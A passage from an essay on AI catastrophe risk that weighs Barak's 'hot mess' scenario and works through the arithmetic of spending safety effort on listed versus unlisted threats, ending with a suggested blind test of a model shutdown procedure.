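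Barak guesses that if AI does turn out badly, it will be through the "hot mess", his catch-all for combinations of threats. The essay describes one such combination. People blame AI for lost jobs and turn against it. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and keeps new models for national security and the laboratories' own research. China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Each of these steps is in somebody's threat model, and the sequence is now written down too, at least in outline, so Barak's guess does not clearly support the claim that catastrophe will come from an unwritten threat model.

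A more practical objection is that an unnamed threat gives people little to work on. An engineer can test whether a model refuses to help with a pathogen, but can't directly test a safeguard against something no one has described, or know when the work is finished. A threat that nobody can specify could also justify almost any restriction. Barak wants restrictions on AI to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks", partly because a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, allowing only the government to use the best models makes it harder for terrorists to get them, but also makes the government much more powerful.

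This is a convincing argument against broad restrictions, but not against broad defences. Faster vaccines and better security for hospital computers don't take anyone's access away, and Barak supports both. The ozone measurements at Halley Bay and the banks' capital also show that a defence can be useful against a threat nobody has named.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

Neither side can prove its estimate, so it helps to know how much the estimate matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, with 8 percentage points from listed pathways and 2 from unlisted ones. The unlisted share, one-fifth, is close to the survey's figure for its catch-all category.

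If safety work removes nine tenths of the listed risk, that risk falls from 8% to 0.8%. The unlisted risk stays at 2%, so the total falls from 10% to 2.8% and the unlisted share rises from 20% to about 71%. The share rises only because the listed risk fell, as with the reactor whose engineers fixed the hazards on their list.

Work on listed threats can still be the better choice when unlisted threats make up most of the remaining risk. Suppose one unit of effort can remove either a tenth of the remaining listed risk or a fiftieth of the unlisted risk. Before the cut, that unit removes 0.8 percentage points of listed risk or 0.04 of unlisted risk, so work on listed threats is 20 times as effective. After the cut, the figures are 0.08 and 0.04, so work on listed threats is still twice as effective, even though they now make up only 29% of the risk.

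Other assumptions give other answers. The table shows how many percentage points of risk one unit of effort removes.

| What one unit removes | Before the cut (8% + 2%) | After the cut (0.8% + 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of listed risk | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| A twentieth of listed risk | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| A fiftieth of unlisted risk | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A twentieth of unlisted risk | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A fiftieth of all risk | 0.20 | 0.056 |
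| A thirtieth of all risk | 0.33 | 0.093 |

The last two rows represent a broad defence most fairly, because a good one also reduces listed risk. If it removes a fiftieth of all risk, it is less effective than the targeted work in the first row, both before and after the cut. If it removes a thirtieth, it is less effective before the cut but more effective afterwards.

The rule for the dam still applies, with targeted work now covering the whole listed share, 1 − *u*. Broad effort is better when

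*b* > *t*(1 − *u*)

If targeted work removes a tenth of listed risk (*t*) and broad work removes a fiftieth of all risk (*b*), broad work removes more risk only if the unlisted share (*u*) is above 80%. If *b* is a thirtieth, the threshold is 67%. With an unlisted share of 71%, broad work would therefore remove more risk than targeted work in the second case but not in the first.

Two things could make broad defences look better than this. The first is that targeted work usually gets harder as it goes on, because people fix the easy problems first. If a unit of targeted work removes only a twentieth of the listed risk left after the cut, it lowers total risk by 0.04 points, which is less than the 0.056 points from a broad defence that removes a fiftieth of all risk, listed and unlisted.

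The second is that opponents may change their plans. Suppose attackers find new methods, so that a fifth of the listed risk that planners remove returns as unlisted risk. The cut of 7.2 points then adds 1.44 points to the unlisted risk, leaving 0.8% listed and 3.44% unlisted, or 4.24% in total. Another unit of targeted work removes 0.08 points of listed risk but adds 0.016 points of unlisted risk, a net reduction of 0.064 points. A broad defence that removes a fiftieth of all risk cuts about 0.085 points, so it now reduces risk more than targeted work does, although it reduced risk less when attackers kept to their plans.

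As with the dam, all of this depends on the broad defence working equally well against unlisted threats. Planners could get some evidence of that by trying a defence on a danger its designers did not have in mind. For example, one team could build a procedure for shutting down a model everywhere it runs, and a second team could invent a fault without telling the first what it is.
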